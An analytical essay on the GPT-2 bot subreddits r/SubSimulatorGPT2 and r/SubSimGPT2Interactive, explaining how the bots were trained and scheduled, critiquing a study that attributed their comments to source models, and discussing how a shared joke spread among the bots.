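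The marks also included the IDs that Reddit gives to every submission and comment. Each text ended with its own ID, and each comment began with the ID of the text it answered. For example, if a submission ended with "k4t7ab", a top-level comment under it began with "k4t7ab" and ended with its own ID, say "m2p9xc". A reply to that comment then began with "m2p9xc".

disumbrationist put the IDs in these positions because GPT-2 can take in only a limited stretch of text at once. Branwen's tutorial describes it as having "a narrow 'window' and no memory whatsoever". With one comment's ID at its end and the same ID at the start of the reply, the two could be close together even when both comments were long. disumbrationist called this an attempt to teach the model the nesting of a thread, and did not report a test of whether it worked. It may not have mattered much. When the script later asked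 for a reply, it put the comment to be answered directly above the gap, so a model that had ignored the IDs and simply responded to the last thing in its prompt would have written much the same threads.

disumbrationist's description of the marks mentions no usernames. In a real subreddit, regulars know one another. They defend their friends, follow an enemy from thread to thread and groan when a certain person turns up. If the files left out the names, a model could learn how members insult a bore, but not which member was the bore, unless people named him in their comments. Any cliques within a subreddit would mostly have vanished at this stage, before a single bot had posted.

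disumbrationist arranged the submissions and comments in an order that imitated Reddit's "sort by top", which puts the highest-scoring ones first, and fine-tuned the model on each file for about 20,000 steps. The code was nshepperd's, and disumbrationist thanked Branwen for a tutorial, probably the one on poetry.

As with the culture war model, 20,000 steps would have covered about 20 million tokens. At the usual four or so characters per token, the files each held 20 to 30 million tokens. So each model was probably trained on its subreddit's text about once, whereas the models that Jiang and colleagues found copying tweets had been trained on theirs ten times. The Reddit bots should therefore have copied far less.

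The bots could still have copied text that appeared in the file many times. Branwen trained a model on a collection of poetry in which every line began with the number of the book it came from. The model once reproduced the opening of Thomas Gray's *Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard* almost word for word before continuing with original verse. The collection contained eight copies of the poem, and Branwen suspected that the book numbers had helped the model learn it. Many subreddits have jokes and stock rants that members paste repeatedly, surely more than eight times in half a million comments. A bot that copied one of these would sound just like a member.

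Disumbrationist fine-tuned the models before the bots posted anything and describes no routine for updating them. The GPT-2 bots could therefore repeat only the arguments already in their training files, whereas the Markov chain bots of 2015 had repeated that week's arguments, at least while their source text was fresh.

### How the script assembled a thread

The script started a thread by choosing a subreddit at random. It prompted that subreddit's model with the marker that opens a submission, and the model generated a title and either a link or some text.

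To produce a top-level comment, the script chose a subreddit and gave that subreddit's model the new submission, followed by the marker that opens a top-level comment, with the submission's ID filled in. The model then generated the text likely to come next in its training file, which was a comment on that submission. For a reply, the prompt contained the submission, the comment to be answered and the marker that opens a reply, again with the right ID. The script produced replies to replies in the same way.

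disumbrationist stopped at about that depth. The text usually became less coherent further down, and the models occasionally began to produce badly formed marks. The longest chain of argument under a submission was therefore a comment, a reply and a reply to the reply. Two people on Reddit can keep a quarrel going for thirty comments, long after everybody else has gone home, but these bots never had room to.

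In some threads, the script picked a subreddit at random before each comment. For example, it might pick r/confession first, and that subreddit's model would write a submission about stealing a colleague's lunch every day for a year. If the script then picked r/wallstreetbets, a subreddit for reckless stock-market speculation, its model might comment about betting against the colleague's sandwiches. If r/conspiracy came next, its model might reply that the company had known about the sandwiches all along.

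The r/wallstreetbets model was trained on a file in which every submission above a comment came from r/wallstreetbets. The lunch thief's confession was marked in the same format, and nothing in disumbrationist's description suggests that the marks named the subreddit it came from. The model therefore continued the thread as if the thief had posted on r/wallstreetbets, although the exchange looks like a meeting of three strangers from different parts of Reddit.

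The prompt did not identify a rival, so if a bot trained on one political subreddit abused a bot trained on a rival one, the first bot can only have been responding to the words in the prompt, as the invented cyclist bot was.

According to disumbrationist, the context for a reply was only the submission and the parent comment, so ten bots could make the same joke under one post without copying each other. If the same rule applied to replies to replies, a bot's prompt would not always include its own earlier comments. For example, if bot A commented, bot B objected, and the script picked A to answer, A's prompt would contain the submission and B's objection but not A's original comment. A might then defend that comment by chance, or agree with B's objection to it.

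### Most replies came from the model that wrote the comment

disumbrationist posted a new thread every 20 to 30 minutes and labelled each one by type. In "mixed" threads, the script chose a new subreddit for every comment, as in the lunch example. In "subreddit-specific" threads, it chose a subreddit for the submission and stuck with it for all the comments. disumbrationist thought that these were usually more coherent, so they made up three quarters of the schedule and mixed threads made up the other quarter. The difference in coherence is what one would expect, since a model trained on r/cats is on firmer ground when it continues text that resembles r/cats.

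So if the two types of thread were about equally long, roughly three in four replies came from the model that had written the comment above. Like the culture war model, the bots mostly wrote both sides of a whole community's conversation.

Engadget's article includes a thread titled "There is nothing wrong with buying a used car". In the text beneath the title, the bot wrote that it wasn't right to just buy a used car, and then that the purpose of a used car was to get you around. A comment read, "That's the dumbest thing I have ever read." Engadget attributed it to "another bot" but doesn't say which type of thread this was. Given the schedule, the comment most likely came from the same model that wrote the submission. That model had already contradicted its title in the first sentence of the text, so it isn't very surprising that it contradicted itself again in a comment.

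The bans in Shane's tweet probably have a similar explanation. When moderators on many subreddits remove something, they post a comment saying which rule it broke. Those notices would have gone into the training files with everything else, and a model could then produce one as a plausible comment under a submission. The bot would have no power to remove the submission, which in most threads would have been its own.

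Mixed threads brought different models together, but the same two rarely replied to each other. Diwan and colleagues collected 401,214 comments, posted by the 108 bots over seven or eight months. If a quarter of those were in mixed threads, that is about 100,000. When the script chooses at random each time, there are 108 × 108, or 11,664, possible pairings of a replying bot with the bot it replies to, so each pairing would have come up about nine times. This assumes that the schedule never changed and that every bot was running from the start, neither of which is certain, but the true figure is unlikely to be large enough for two bots to form a relationship.

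Even with those nine meetings, the bots could not form a faction. Each prompt came from the current thread alone, so when the r/conspiracy bot answered the r/confession bot in October, neither model retained anything from their exchange in August. The script also decided which thread a bot joined, which comment it answered and when, so a bot could not seek out or support another bot, ignore a comment or leave a thread.

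A thread could still look like the work of a coordinated group. In a subreddit-specific thread, every comment came from a model trained on the same community, so if most of that community's members agreed on something, most of the comments would too. If ten comments in a row abused the same politician, a reader could mistake them for ten allies supporting one another, although the script had drawn all ten from one model.

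### Hybrid threads: a subreddit in the style of Lovecraft

disumbrationist occasionally posted a third type of thread, called a "hybrid", in which two models wrote each comment together. One was a subreddit's model and the other was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on text from outside Reddit. The first styles were the novelists H. P. Lovecraft and Marcel Proust, the essayist G. K. Chesterton and the Bible. disumbrationist wanted to see, for example, a thread from r/the_donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, in which every comment sounded like Chesterton.

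Several earlier attempts to combine two models had failed. The method that worked does the combining one token at a time. Each model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Call the subreddit model's probability for a given token s and the style model's t, and let w be the weight of the style model, a number between 0 and 1. The program first computes, for every token,

r = √((1 − w) × s² + w × t²)

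It then divides each r by the sum of all the r values, so the results add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities.

In an example with only two possible tokens, the subreddit model gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. The style model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and w is 0.3.

- For the first token, r = √(0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.01) = √0.255, or about 0.505.
- For the second, r = √(0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.81) = √0.355, or about 0.596.

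The two add up to 1.101. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.46 for the first token and 0.54 for the second. The subreddit model gave the first token a higher probability, but the style model made the second more likely overall, even with less than a third of the weight.

disumbrationist described this as essentially averaging, and here an ordinary weighted average would give nearly the same answer, 0.45 and 0.55. The squares matter more when the models disagree completely. If the subreddit model is certain of one token and the style model is certain of another, an ordinary average with w = 0.3 would give the style model's token a probability of 0.30. The formula gives it about 0.40, so the style model had rather more influence than its weight suggests.

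disumbrationist began with equal weights and found that the author's style tended to overwhelm the subreddit. From the comments alone, it was sometimes hard to tell which subreddit's model was involved. In the example above, w = 0.5 would move the probabilities to about 0.38 and 0.62, which isn't a dramatic change for one token, but a comment contains dozens of them. The influence may also build up, because both models predict the next token from the text so far. After a few of Lovecraft's adjectives, even the subreddit's model has a rather gloomy sentence to continue. disumbrationist was still trying different values when the first hybrids went up, and was leaning towards 0.3 for most pairs.

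The program treated the marks separately because the style models had never trained on them. For the marks and for line breaks, it used the subreddit model's probabilities unchanged and scaled the other tokens' probabilities to fill the remainder. If the subreddit model gave a 10% chance that the comment would end at a certain point, the combined model did too, and the other tokens shared the remaining 90%. Without the exception for line breaks, titles and many comments tended to run far too long. The program then drew the next token from the 40 most probable ones.

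The hybrids were less coherent than the normal threads, especially when the subreddit's subject was far from the author's. Comment IDs sometimes appeared mid-sentence because the style models treated them as ordinary text. disumbrationist posted only hybrids for the first 24 hours and admitted to having "slightly cherry-picked" them.

The usual subreddit accounts posted the hybrids, and only the thread's label showed that a second model was involved. Readers normally recognise a community by what its members talk about and how they talk, which usually go together. The hybrids roughly separated the two and let disumbrationist adjust the mixture with a single number, w. At w = 0.5, a subreddit's account could lose much of its recognisable voice while keeping the same name.

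### One model behind every account, from January 2020

On 12 January 2020, disumbrationist replaced the separate models with a single model. It was the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on submissions and comments from all the subreddits.

The difficulty of training was probably part of the reason the bots shared one model instead of each having its own. OpenAI had released the largest GPT-2 only in November 2019, and it did not fit on the graphics cards that Branwen and a collaborator, Shawn Presser, were using for their poetry. They had to fine-tune it slowly on a group of borrowed, more specialised processors. Doing that once for a forum is a big job for a hobbyist, and doing it more than a hundred times would have been impractical.

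To write as a particular subreddit, the new model needed some signal of which one to imitate. The signal was most likely a label among the marks at the start of the text, a method that other people had already shown to work. *CTRL* (2019) describes a model of 1.63 billion parameters trained with "control codes", labels that a user puts in front of a prompt to choose a subject or style. *BOLD* (2021), which tested that model for bias, traces two of the codes to single subreddits. "Opinion" comes from r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of a belief, and "Thought" comes from r/showerthoughts, which collects idle observations.

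Branwen's poetry model had shown a small sign of the same ability. In what Branwen acknowledged were only a few samples, the book number changed after the first line, and the lines that followed did not draw on the first line's words or rhyme with them. This suggests that the model had learned to treat a new number as the start of a different voice.

After the change, r/SubSimulatorGPT2's bots no longer had separate models. Until January, the r/cats bot had its own weights, which started from OpenAI's pre-trained GPT-2 and were then fine-tuned only on r/cats. Afterwards, a shared model wrote the bot's text when the script prompted it for r/cats. Training on r/conspiracy adjusted the same weights, so one community's bot could pick up a little of another's manner. It is unclear how much this happened. The combined training might also have made the bots more distinct, because the model could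 predict text from all the subreddits better by distinguishing between them.

The upgrade also ended conversations between different models, which had made up about a quarter of the threads. Afterward, a single model wrote every comment, even in mixed threads. An r/atheism bot might still argue with an r/Christianity bot, but the argument now resembled the culture war thread of 2019, with an account name added to each side. Diwan and colleagues describe their data as the work of 108 different language models, which is correct only for comments from before 12 January. Their collection stops that month, so there can't be many later ones.

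Accounts running on identical weights might still have split into hostile factions if each had kept a record of its past interactions and could choose whom to answer. But disumbrationist mentions only two differences between the old system and the new one, the size of the model and the combined training, and neither gave the bots a memory or let them choose whom to answer.

For the upgrade, disumbrationist trained the new model on text people had written in the subreddits the bots imitated, and left out the bots' own comments. By January 2020 the bots had posted about 400,000 comments, nearly as much as disumbrationist had taken from a typical subreddit. If those had gone into the combined dataset, the new model could have learned phrases that happened to recur on r/SubSimulatorGPT2.

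## What the SubSimulatorGPT2 bots reproduced, and how well it was measured

disumbrationist's notes explain how the bots worked. The evidence about what they actually wrote comes from journalists who visited in the forum's first weeks, and from three computer scientists who later collected the comments and measured them.

### What journalists saw in June 2019

The Verge published the most detailed early article, which gotcha! reposted as *There's a subreddit populated entirely by AI personifications of other subreddits*. By 9 June, Synced's weekly AI news digest, *Chatbots, AI Generated Fake Faces & Carbon Footprints* (2019), had linked to it.

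The reporter was impressed by how well the bots had picked up the "verbal tics" of their subreddits. The r/AskScience bot asked what would happen if the world stopped spinning. The r/tifu bot (short for "today I fucked up") told a rambling story about a night of drinking. The r/4chan bot used homophobic slurs, argued about Star Wars and called for dank memes.

The bots also picked up habits common to all of Reddit. Redditors often quote a line from another comment before answering it, and the bots did the same but made up the quotations. One bot credited *The Godfather* with a line about a KFC worker who plans to build a plane and bomb the Soviet Union. Others linked to YouTube videos and pictures that didn't exist. A bot writing a reply had the comment above in its prompt and could have quoted it accurately, so the invented quotations suggest that the models had learned what a reply looks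 like better than how to answer a comment.

The r/Conservative bot posted a link whose title accused Israel of beating Palestinian children at gunpoint. The URL looked like a story in The Telegraph, a British newspaper, but the story didn't exist. The reporter thought a right-wing paper was a fitting choice. The headline fits less well, since American conservatives mostly side with Israel. A real member might have posted such a headline to mock it, but the bot may have just combined a newspaper that members read with an accusation they would reject.

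The reporter also recommended a thread full of r/AmItheAsshole bots, all asking who the asshole was. On the real subreddit, people describe their own quarrels and readers judge who was in the wrong. In this thread, as in most on the forum, a single model almost certainly wrote both the story and the judgments.

Other journalists mostly described the forum's mood, and none of them counted anything. Engadget found many of the posts sarcastic or mean-spirited and others helpful, and called the forum a caricature of Reddit's "worst tendencies", although the article mixes up the two simulators. The A.V. Club picked out threads about cats, films and food, and enjoyed their "circuitous arguments, little sniping insults, and weird snobbishness".

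### Why the best threads are weak evidence

The bots wrote 401,214 comments between June 2019 and January 2020, roughly 1,800 a day. If only one in 500 was startlingly apt, the forum still produced about a hundred such comments a month, far more than a journalist needs for an article. The article would have looked much the same if the rate had been one in ten, so a reader can't tell from a handful of good examples how common such comments were.

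People selected the material at several points. disumbrationist chose entertaining subreddits and the better hybrid threads, and in *What is this?* invited visitors to highlight particular threads on a companion subreddit, r/SubSimulatorGPT2Meta. Shane then shared the forum on Twitter, and journalists chose examples from it. disumbrationist doesn't describe any filtering of the ordinary threads, but The Verge's reporter couldn't tell how automatic the posting was, and disumbrationist hadn't answered the reporter's questions when the article came out.

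This selection probably affected how hostile the forum seemed as well as how clever. In the article that gotcha! reposted, the first example is the r/Bitcoin bot arguing with the bot for r/ShittyFoodPorn, a subreddit for pictures of bad meals. That is funnier than the r/Bitcoin bot agreeing with itself. But bots talking to themselves would have been much more common, since three quarters of the scheduled threads used only one subreddit's model. Someone who knew the forum only from the press would therefore have overestimated how often bots from different communities met, and probably how often they fought.

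Readers also knew which community each bot imitated before they read its posts and comments. If you know a comment comes from the r/Conservative bot, you will look for conservatism in it, and you may find some in a remark that would have seemed neutral under another name.

### Comparing the bots with their communities

Diwan and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They collected the comments in bulk, took random samples and tested whether a program could identify a bot from its text alone. They wanted to trace machine-written text to its source, because a propagandist can fine-tune a public model such as GPT-2 and nobody would know which version had produced a given post. Earlier researchers had tried to distinguish at most eight or so pre-trained models, usually with text generated for the purpose. r/SubSimulatorGPT2 had 108 fine-tuned models that had been writing for months without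 any researcher's involvement.

They mistakenly call each bot "GPT2 small (345 MB)", but 345 is the number of parameters in millions. At the usual four bytes per parameter, the model would take up about 1.4 gigabytes. "Small" normally refers to the version that OpenAI released first, and disumbrationist used the next size up.

Diwan and colleagues' data end in January 2020, when disumbrationist replaced the separate models with a shared one. The announcement's title, listed in the *'GPT non-fiction' directory* on Gwern Branwen's website, also mentions adding 22 new bots. Subtracting these from the final list of 130 leaves 108, the number in the paper, so data collection probably stopped around the time of the switch. The findings therefore describe the separately trained bots and don't apply to the later forum.

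For each subreddit, Diwan and colleagues took 1,000 random comments by the bot and 1,000 by human members. They measured the average number of words and of sentences in a comment, and how much each varied from comment to comment. They then correlated the bots' figures with the humans' across the 108 subreddits. All four correlations were above 0.83, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

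In other words, if a community's members wrote long comments, its bot did too. Comment length is a real but modest group marker. disumbrationist had marked the end of every comment in the training files, so each model had hundreds of thousands of examples of where its community usually stopped. A high correlation doesn't mean that the lengths match. If every bot's comments were exactly half as long as its members' comments, the correlation would still be 1.

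The correlation for vocabulary size was 0.76, and the humans generally used more different words than the bots. For readability it was 0.84. Here Diwan and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The bots' text had an average readability score of 16.8 and the humans' 11.5, and Diwan and colleagues concluded that the bots' text was harder to read. The bots' text may only have lacked full stops. The r/tifu bot's story about drinking includes the words "I drink and my friend drinks, we go to another bar" in the middle of a sentence of 29 words and 35 syllables, which scores about 10. Replacing that comma with a full stop lowers the score to about 4.3, a bigger difference than the average gap between the bots and the humans.

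Diwan and colleagues also cite what they consider high scores on four measures of text quality, including 0.58 on BLEU, as evidence that the bots were coherent. BLEU, which was designed for machine translation, measures how many short runs of words in a translation also appear in a human translation of the same passage. A bot's comment isn't a version of any particular human comment, so a high score here mostly shows that bots and humans used the same common phrases, and perhaps that some bots copied. The paper's excerpts are better evidence of coherence, but there are only three.

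### Bots that shared more words than people did

Diwan and colleagues compared vocabularies using Jaccard similarity, the number of words that appear in both of two samples divided by the number that appear in either. For every pair of subreddits, they compared humans with humans, bots with bots, and bots with humans. A bot's vocabulary overlapped much more with that of its own community than with those of the others. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the bots had picked up their subreddits' particular words.

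On average, though, the bots' vocabularies overlapped with one another much more than the human communities' did. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to each bot having started as the same pre-trained GPT-2 and kept much of that model's vocabulary after fine-tuning. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the bots converged on a common way of talking by reading each other's comments, which would have been group behaviour formed by interaction.

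The bots' smaller vocabularies could have had the same effect even without a shared base model. Suppose that the members of r/cats and r/wallstreetbets each use 4,000 different words in 1,000 comments, and that 1,500 words appear in both samples. The total number of different words is 6,500, so the similarity is 1,500 divided by 6,500, or 0.23. If each bot leaves out 1,000 of its community's rarer words, none of which the other community uses, the similarity rises to 1,500 divided by 4,500, or 0.33, although neither bot has adopted any words from the other. Language models tend to lose rare words, particularly if the program draws only from the most probable tokens, as disumbrationist's did for the hybrids.

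A small part of the overlap may have come from the bots' exposure to each other. In a mixed thread, the r/wallstreetbets bot might comment on a post about a sick cat, and its comment would contain words like "vet" that its community seldom uses. Any such influence ended with the thread.

Comparing the first month's comments with the last month's would help to separate these explanations. The overlap should stay about the same if it comes from a shared base model, a shortage of rare words or the mixed threads, and grow only if vocabulary spread from bot to bot. Diwan and colleagues analysed all the months together, and nobody seems to have made the comparison. Given how disumbrationist built the forum, I'd expect it to show no growth.

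### Naming the bot from a single comment

For their main experiment, Diwan and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the 108 bots had written a comment. They trained it on 800 comments from each bot, checked its progress on another 100 and tested it on another 200. They dropped comments of five tokens or fewer, cut long ones off at 75 tokens and replaced every link with a standard tag.

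The best version used RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. Diwan and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort the bots' comments, so that comments by the same bot would tend to get similar numbers. They then trained a small second network to predict from those numbers which bot wrote a comment.

Recall is the share of a bot's comments that the classifier correctly credited to it. Precision is the share of the comments credited to a bot that it had actually written. Averaged over all 108 bots, recall was 43.6% and precision 46.0%. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. The right bot was among the classifier's ten most likely candidates for 69.7% of the comments. With only 10 bots to choose from, recall rose to 61.7% and precision to 63.0%.

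The bots' comments therefore contained markers of their group that a classifier could detect, but even among ten bots it got more than a third of the comments wrong. Some mistakes were probably forgivable, because the 108 subreddits included similar ones such as r/askmen and r/askwomen. Others must have been unavoidable; the insult under the used-car post, for example, was long enough to stay in the data but could have come from almost any subreddit. A rude remark like this makes a thread look like a fight between groups without showing which group the speaker belongs to.

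Diwan and colleagues then let the classifier decline to answer when its two likeliest candidates were nearly tied. Precision rose to more than 87% and recall fell to 27%, which implies that it answered for only about 31 comments in every 100 and got 27 right. Before it could decline, its best guess for the other 69 or so had been right about 16 times, or 23% of the time. So roughly a third of the comments were easy to match to their subreddit, and the rest were much harder. People who share a bot's comment because it sounds exactly like its subreddit are choosing from the comments that were easy to match.

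The classifier's results may also have been inflated by comments from the same thread appearing in both the training and test data. In most threads, one bot wrote all the comments under a submission. Each bot wrote about 3,700 comments, and the posting schedule implies about 30 comments to a thread, so a test comment from such a thread would typically have had about six others from the same thread in the training data. The classifier could then have learned to link talk of used cars to a certain bot without learning anything about that bot's community. Diwan and colleagues don't mention keeping whole threads in either the training or the test data. However, they found that the results stopped improving after about 400 training comments for each bot. If comments from the same thread had helped much, having twice as many of them should have improved the results, so this problem is probably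 minor.

### Mostly subject matter

Diwan and colleagues tried several other ways of turning a comment into numbers. The comparison gives some idea of what made a bot recognisable.

| What the classifier had to work with | Best recall among 108 bots |
|---|---|
| How predictable each word was to ordinary pre-trained models | 7.0% |
| 220 features of writing style, such as word length, function words and misspellings | 16.3% |
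| Standard numerical representations of the words' meanings | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa without further training | 34.8% |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on the bots' comments | 43.6% |

The predictability method distinguishes machine text from human text well, but it was nearly useless for telling these bots apart. Diwan and colleagues suggest that pre-training affected word probabilities more than fine-tuning did, so the method mostly detected what the bots had in common.

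The style features, which come from research on identifying anonymous authors, did much worse than the meanings of the words. This suggests that the bots differed more in what they wrote about than in how they wrote, though the comparison is imperfect because the style features include a few measures of content. Diwan and colleagues likewise describe the patterns their classifier found as topic-specific.

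Topic is a weak marker of group membership, because a visitor who asks r/cats about a limping kitten uses the same nouns as the regulars. It is weakest where rival communities discuss the same subject and differ only in their opinions, as r/atheism and r/Christianity do. The paper doesn't give separate results for pairs like these.

Diwan and colleagues also didn't test whether the bots reproduced their communities' opinions, as Jiang and colleagues did when they compared their two party models with a national survey. Two comments quoted in the Diwan paper show why this matters. The r/conspiracy bot's comment begins with the elite working to control things, then expresses doubt that they have the manpower to control the global economy, so it uses believers' vocabulary to make a sceptical point. The r/wallstreetbets bot's comment mentions "puts", which are bets that a price will fall, but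 only to say that it won't buy any for a week because the market is too volatile. That is cautious for a subreddit known for recklessness. Real members do write such things, so neither comment is a bad imitation. Diwan and colleagues use them to show that the bots had the right vocabulary and style, which they did, but the comments would be misleading as evidence of what the communities believe.

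### The distance between socialists and conservatives

To see how fine-tuning had changed RoBERTa, Diwan and colleagues plotted comments by some of the bots using t-SNE, a technique designed to place similar items near each other on a flat surface. Comments by the r/wallstreetbets bot formed the most distinct cluster. Those by the r/science and r/askscience bots were close together, and those by the r/socialism and r/conservative bots were far apart. This chart is the finding most likely to be mistaken for evidence of factions.

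Diwan and colleagues attribute the last gap to the two subreddits probably having less subject matter in common. They make no claim about hostility, and the chart couldn't support one. t-SNE is designed to show which items are neighbours, and it often distorts the distances between separate clusters. Diwan and colleagues had also trained RoBERTa to tell the bots apart, which tends to push each bot's comments away from the other bots' comments, whether or not their subreddits are hostile to each other.

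Hostility might even have brought the two clusters closer than if the subreddits had ignored each other, by giving them more words in common. Socialists who attack conservatives often use the word "conservative" and the names of conservative politicians, and so do conservatives.

Testing for hostility would require looking at pairs of comments, to see whether the r/socialism bot was ruder to the r/conservative bot than to other bots. The classifier processed each comment separately, without information about which comment it answered. Diwan and colleagues write that the bots "organically interact with each other", but disumbrationist's script arranged the replies, and any two bots probably answered each other too rarely to measure hostility between them.

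Diwan and colleagues don't mention removing the hybrid threads, so a comment that the paper attributes to one subreddit's model could have come partly from a model trained on Lovecraft. These threads were probably too few to change the results much.

### Later work on tracing machine text

Diwan and colleagues released their dataset with their paper in August 2021, but later researchers seem to have made little use of it. *Deciphering Textual Authenticity* (2024) tests methods of detecting machine-written text on a different dataset, called RedditBot. Its 887 machine-written comments came from a single bot running on GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, which posted as u/thegentlemetre on r/AskReddit, an ordinary subreddit for human users.

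*Matching Pairs* (2023) describes an attempt at the reverse problem, tracing fine-tuned models back to the pre-trained models they came from. It succeeded for 8 of 10 models. This fits with the Reddit bots' shared style, since fine-tuning evidently leaves much of the base model in place.

By 2026, general-purpose models could do some of this without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had generated. For the other eight companies in the study, accuracy was at most 35%. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, found the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

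Such a model would quite possibly beat Diwan and colleagues' classifier on the 108 bots, since it has probably read a great deal of Reddit. But it would still only be recognising markers, which can point to the wrong source. Desai and colleagues found that the models usually attributed text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. They suggest that developers may have trained some of these models on other companies' output. If that happened with Kimi, it would have picked up Claude's style much as the r/cats bot picked up its community's, and an observer who grouped the two by their writing would be putting competitors' products on the same side.

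## r/SubSimGPT2Interactive: many owners, human guests and a shared joke

One hobbyist ran every bot on r/SubSimulatorGPT2, and a script chose at random which one posted next. r/SubSimGPT2Interactive, which was open by 2020, had many bot owners and no central script. Each owner trained a model, gave it a Reddit account and kept it running. People could post in the same threads as the bots. The forum's rules required owners to have their bots verified.

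Whelan-Shamy and Carlon (2023), in *The Imperial Haiku Commission Approves This Message*, did an ethnographic study of how the forum's people and bots behaved and what rules they followed. The title refers to an official body that one bot invented and other bots then began to mention. This is the closest thing to group behaviour formed by interaction that observers reported on the early bot forums, though the researchers give it only a few sentences.

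### How an owner made a bot

Hobbyists could build a bot with ssi-bot, a free program written for the forum. The owner picked one or more subreddits, and a script downloaded their posts from Pushshift's archive. A second script turned the posts into a text file, with markers much like disumbrationist's. The owner then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the file, either at home or on a graphics card that Google provided free for eight to twelve hours at a time.

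Once the model was ready, the program could run on an old laptop. It gave the model the text of a Reddit comment and used the model's continuation as its reply. It checked for words on a list that the owner could extend and used Detoxify, a small language model trained to recognise insults, threats and other offensive writing.

These bots were smaller than disumbrationist's. ssi-bot's developers recommended training the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 6 to 10 megabytes of text, roughly a tenth of what disumbrationist had used for each subreddit. They warned that a model trained on less than 6 megabytes was likely to overfit.

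They also warned owners that Reddit had banned bots that used the program, along with their owners' main accounts and any other accounts at the same internet address. Reddit might ban a bot over a comment that the forum's moderators had already removed, and the moderators could not reverse the ban. The developers therefore advised owners to train on harmless subreddits. They gave the example of a bot trained on r/history, where talk of Nazis is normal, which might bring up Nazis under an unrelated post.

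### Characters assembled from several subreddits

disumbrationist had given each bot one subreddit, but owners on the interactive forum often combined several. According to Whelan-Shamy and Carlon, u/Chess-GPT2 learned from r/chess, r/chessporn (which, despite its name, is for pictures of chess) and r/highIQsociety. u/OldGodsLover-bot trained on subreddits about ancient religion, such as r/paganism and r/Hellenism, and u/Conspiracy_GPT2 on r/conspiracies, r/conspiracytheories and r/aliens. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the forum's group has uploaded Christian, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist bots, a "cryptobro" and a sports fan. In June 2022 a member added SubSimGPT2Interactive's *Godless_GPT2_Bot* (2022). That was a promising cast for a religious war, but nobody seems to have recorded whether one broke out.

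The chess bot's owner combined chess players with members of a high-IQ society, perhaps because the stereotype was funny. No real subreddit has a mixture like this. The bot still inherited its group identity, but part of it came from the owner's idea of what chess players are like.

This complicates Whelan-Shamy and Carlon's reading of a thread in which another bot asked whether it was hard to think of an alternative to socialism that did without the state and the worker. The chess bot replied, "No, we don't need to make a society of people who don't work." The researchers describe the tone as "elitist" and trace it to the communities the bot had learned from.

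One line is too little evidence for that interpretation. The question already mentioned socialism and the worker, so almost any GPT-2 bot might have replied about society and work. The opinion isn't especially elitist either, since the Soviet constitution of 1936 included the principle that anyone who does not work shall not eat. The researchers also knew the bot's name and training subreddits when they interpreted its reply. The conspiracy bot's answer in the same thread, "there is a method to everything. You're not going to see it", does sound like its sources, but it would sound that way under most posts.

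A fairer test would be to ask the chess bot and several others the same question a hundred times each, remove the names, and have people who don't know the bots rate the replies for elitism. If the chess bot scored highest, its owner could retrain it without r/highIQsociety and see whether the difference disappeared.

### The ban of u/Uncle-Joe-Bot

u/Uncle-Joe-Bot had trained on r/The_Donald, r/Incels, r/Conservative and r/Conspiracy. Reddit had closed r/Incels in 2017, so the bot was reviving the voice of a community that the site had already thrown out. Its own ban came in 2020. Whelan-Shamy and Carlon present this as an example of the forum setting standards for itself, with moderators removing hateful posts and bots. They don't quote any of the bot's posts, and they leave open whether the moderators or Reddit imposed the ban.

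Hostile text had to get past several people and programs to stay on the forum. Owners had reason to avoid hostile subreddits, ssi-bot screened what its models wrote, and the moderators and Reddit could remove what got through. Whelan-Shamy and Carlon found the bots playful, but that is weak evidence of how bots behave when left to themselves, because people kept removing the ones that weren't playful.

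The ban also counts against Whelan-Shamy and Carlon's claim that the bots, designers and moderators had "the same ontological status", meaning that all were participants of the same kind. People could retrain a bot, ban it or switch it off. Whelan-Shamy and Carlon write that bots also helped with moderation, but a bot could do so only because a person had given it that power.

### The Imperial Haiku Commission

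u/Urist_Chensusaku, a verified GPT-2 bot, was the first to mention the Commission, in a post that read "Dear comrades, Imperial Haiku Commission approves this message". Whelan-Shamy and Carlon report that other bots adopted the phrase, repeated it and commented on it, and that the Commission exists nowhere outside the forum. They regard it as "lore" that the bots created together. They give no dates, no count of the later uses and no example of one.

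Part of the phrase comes from American political advertising. Candidates have to state in their broadcast advertisements that they approve the message, and people have parodied the formula for years. The name may be new, but checking that would mean searching the bot's training text, and the researchers don't list its subreddits. Urist is a stock name for a dwarf in the computer game Dwarf Fortress, which may be a clue. GPT-2 often invents names, and had earlier given disumbrationist a politician called "The Bert Sander", but it is unusual for other bots to pick one up as they did here.

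They may simply have copied it from the thread. ssi-bot gives its model the comment to be answered, and small language models readily repeat the text they are given. For example, the forum's regulars later opened a second forum on Lemmy, a network of independently run sites resembling Reddit, where a person asked why the bots still used GPT-2 when better models were available. A bot called JohnnyTruant_GPT2 began its answer by repeating two of the person's sentences word for word, including an offer to help train a replacement. In another post, on *SubSimGPT2Interactive on Lemmy*, a bot claiming to be an Olympic fighter wrote "Russian Anti-Doping Agency" more than a dozen times in one paragraph, without any prompting from another bot.

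Copying within threads dies out if each use of a phrase leads to fewer than one further use. Suppose that a comment mentioning the Commission gets two replies on average, and that one reply in four repeats the name. Each use then produces half a new one, and the expected total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 1 / (1 − ½) = 2

So the joke would usually end after a couple of comments. But u/Urist_Chensusaku's model had produced the phrase once and may have been prone to produce it again. If the bot restarted the joke three times a week, the phrase would appear about six times a week for as long as the bot ran. To a visitor this would look like an established custom, although no other bot had retained anything.

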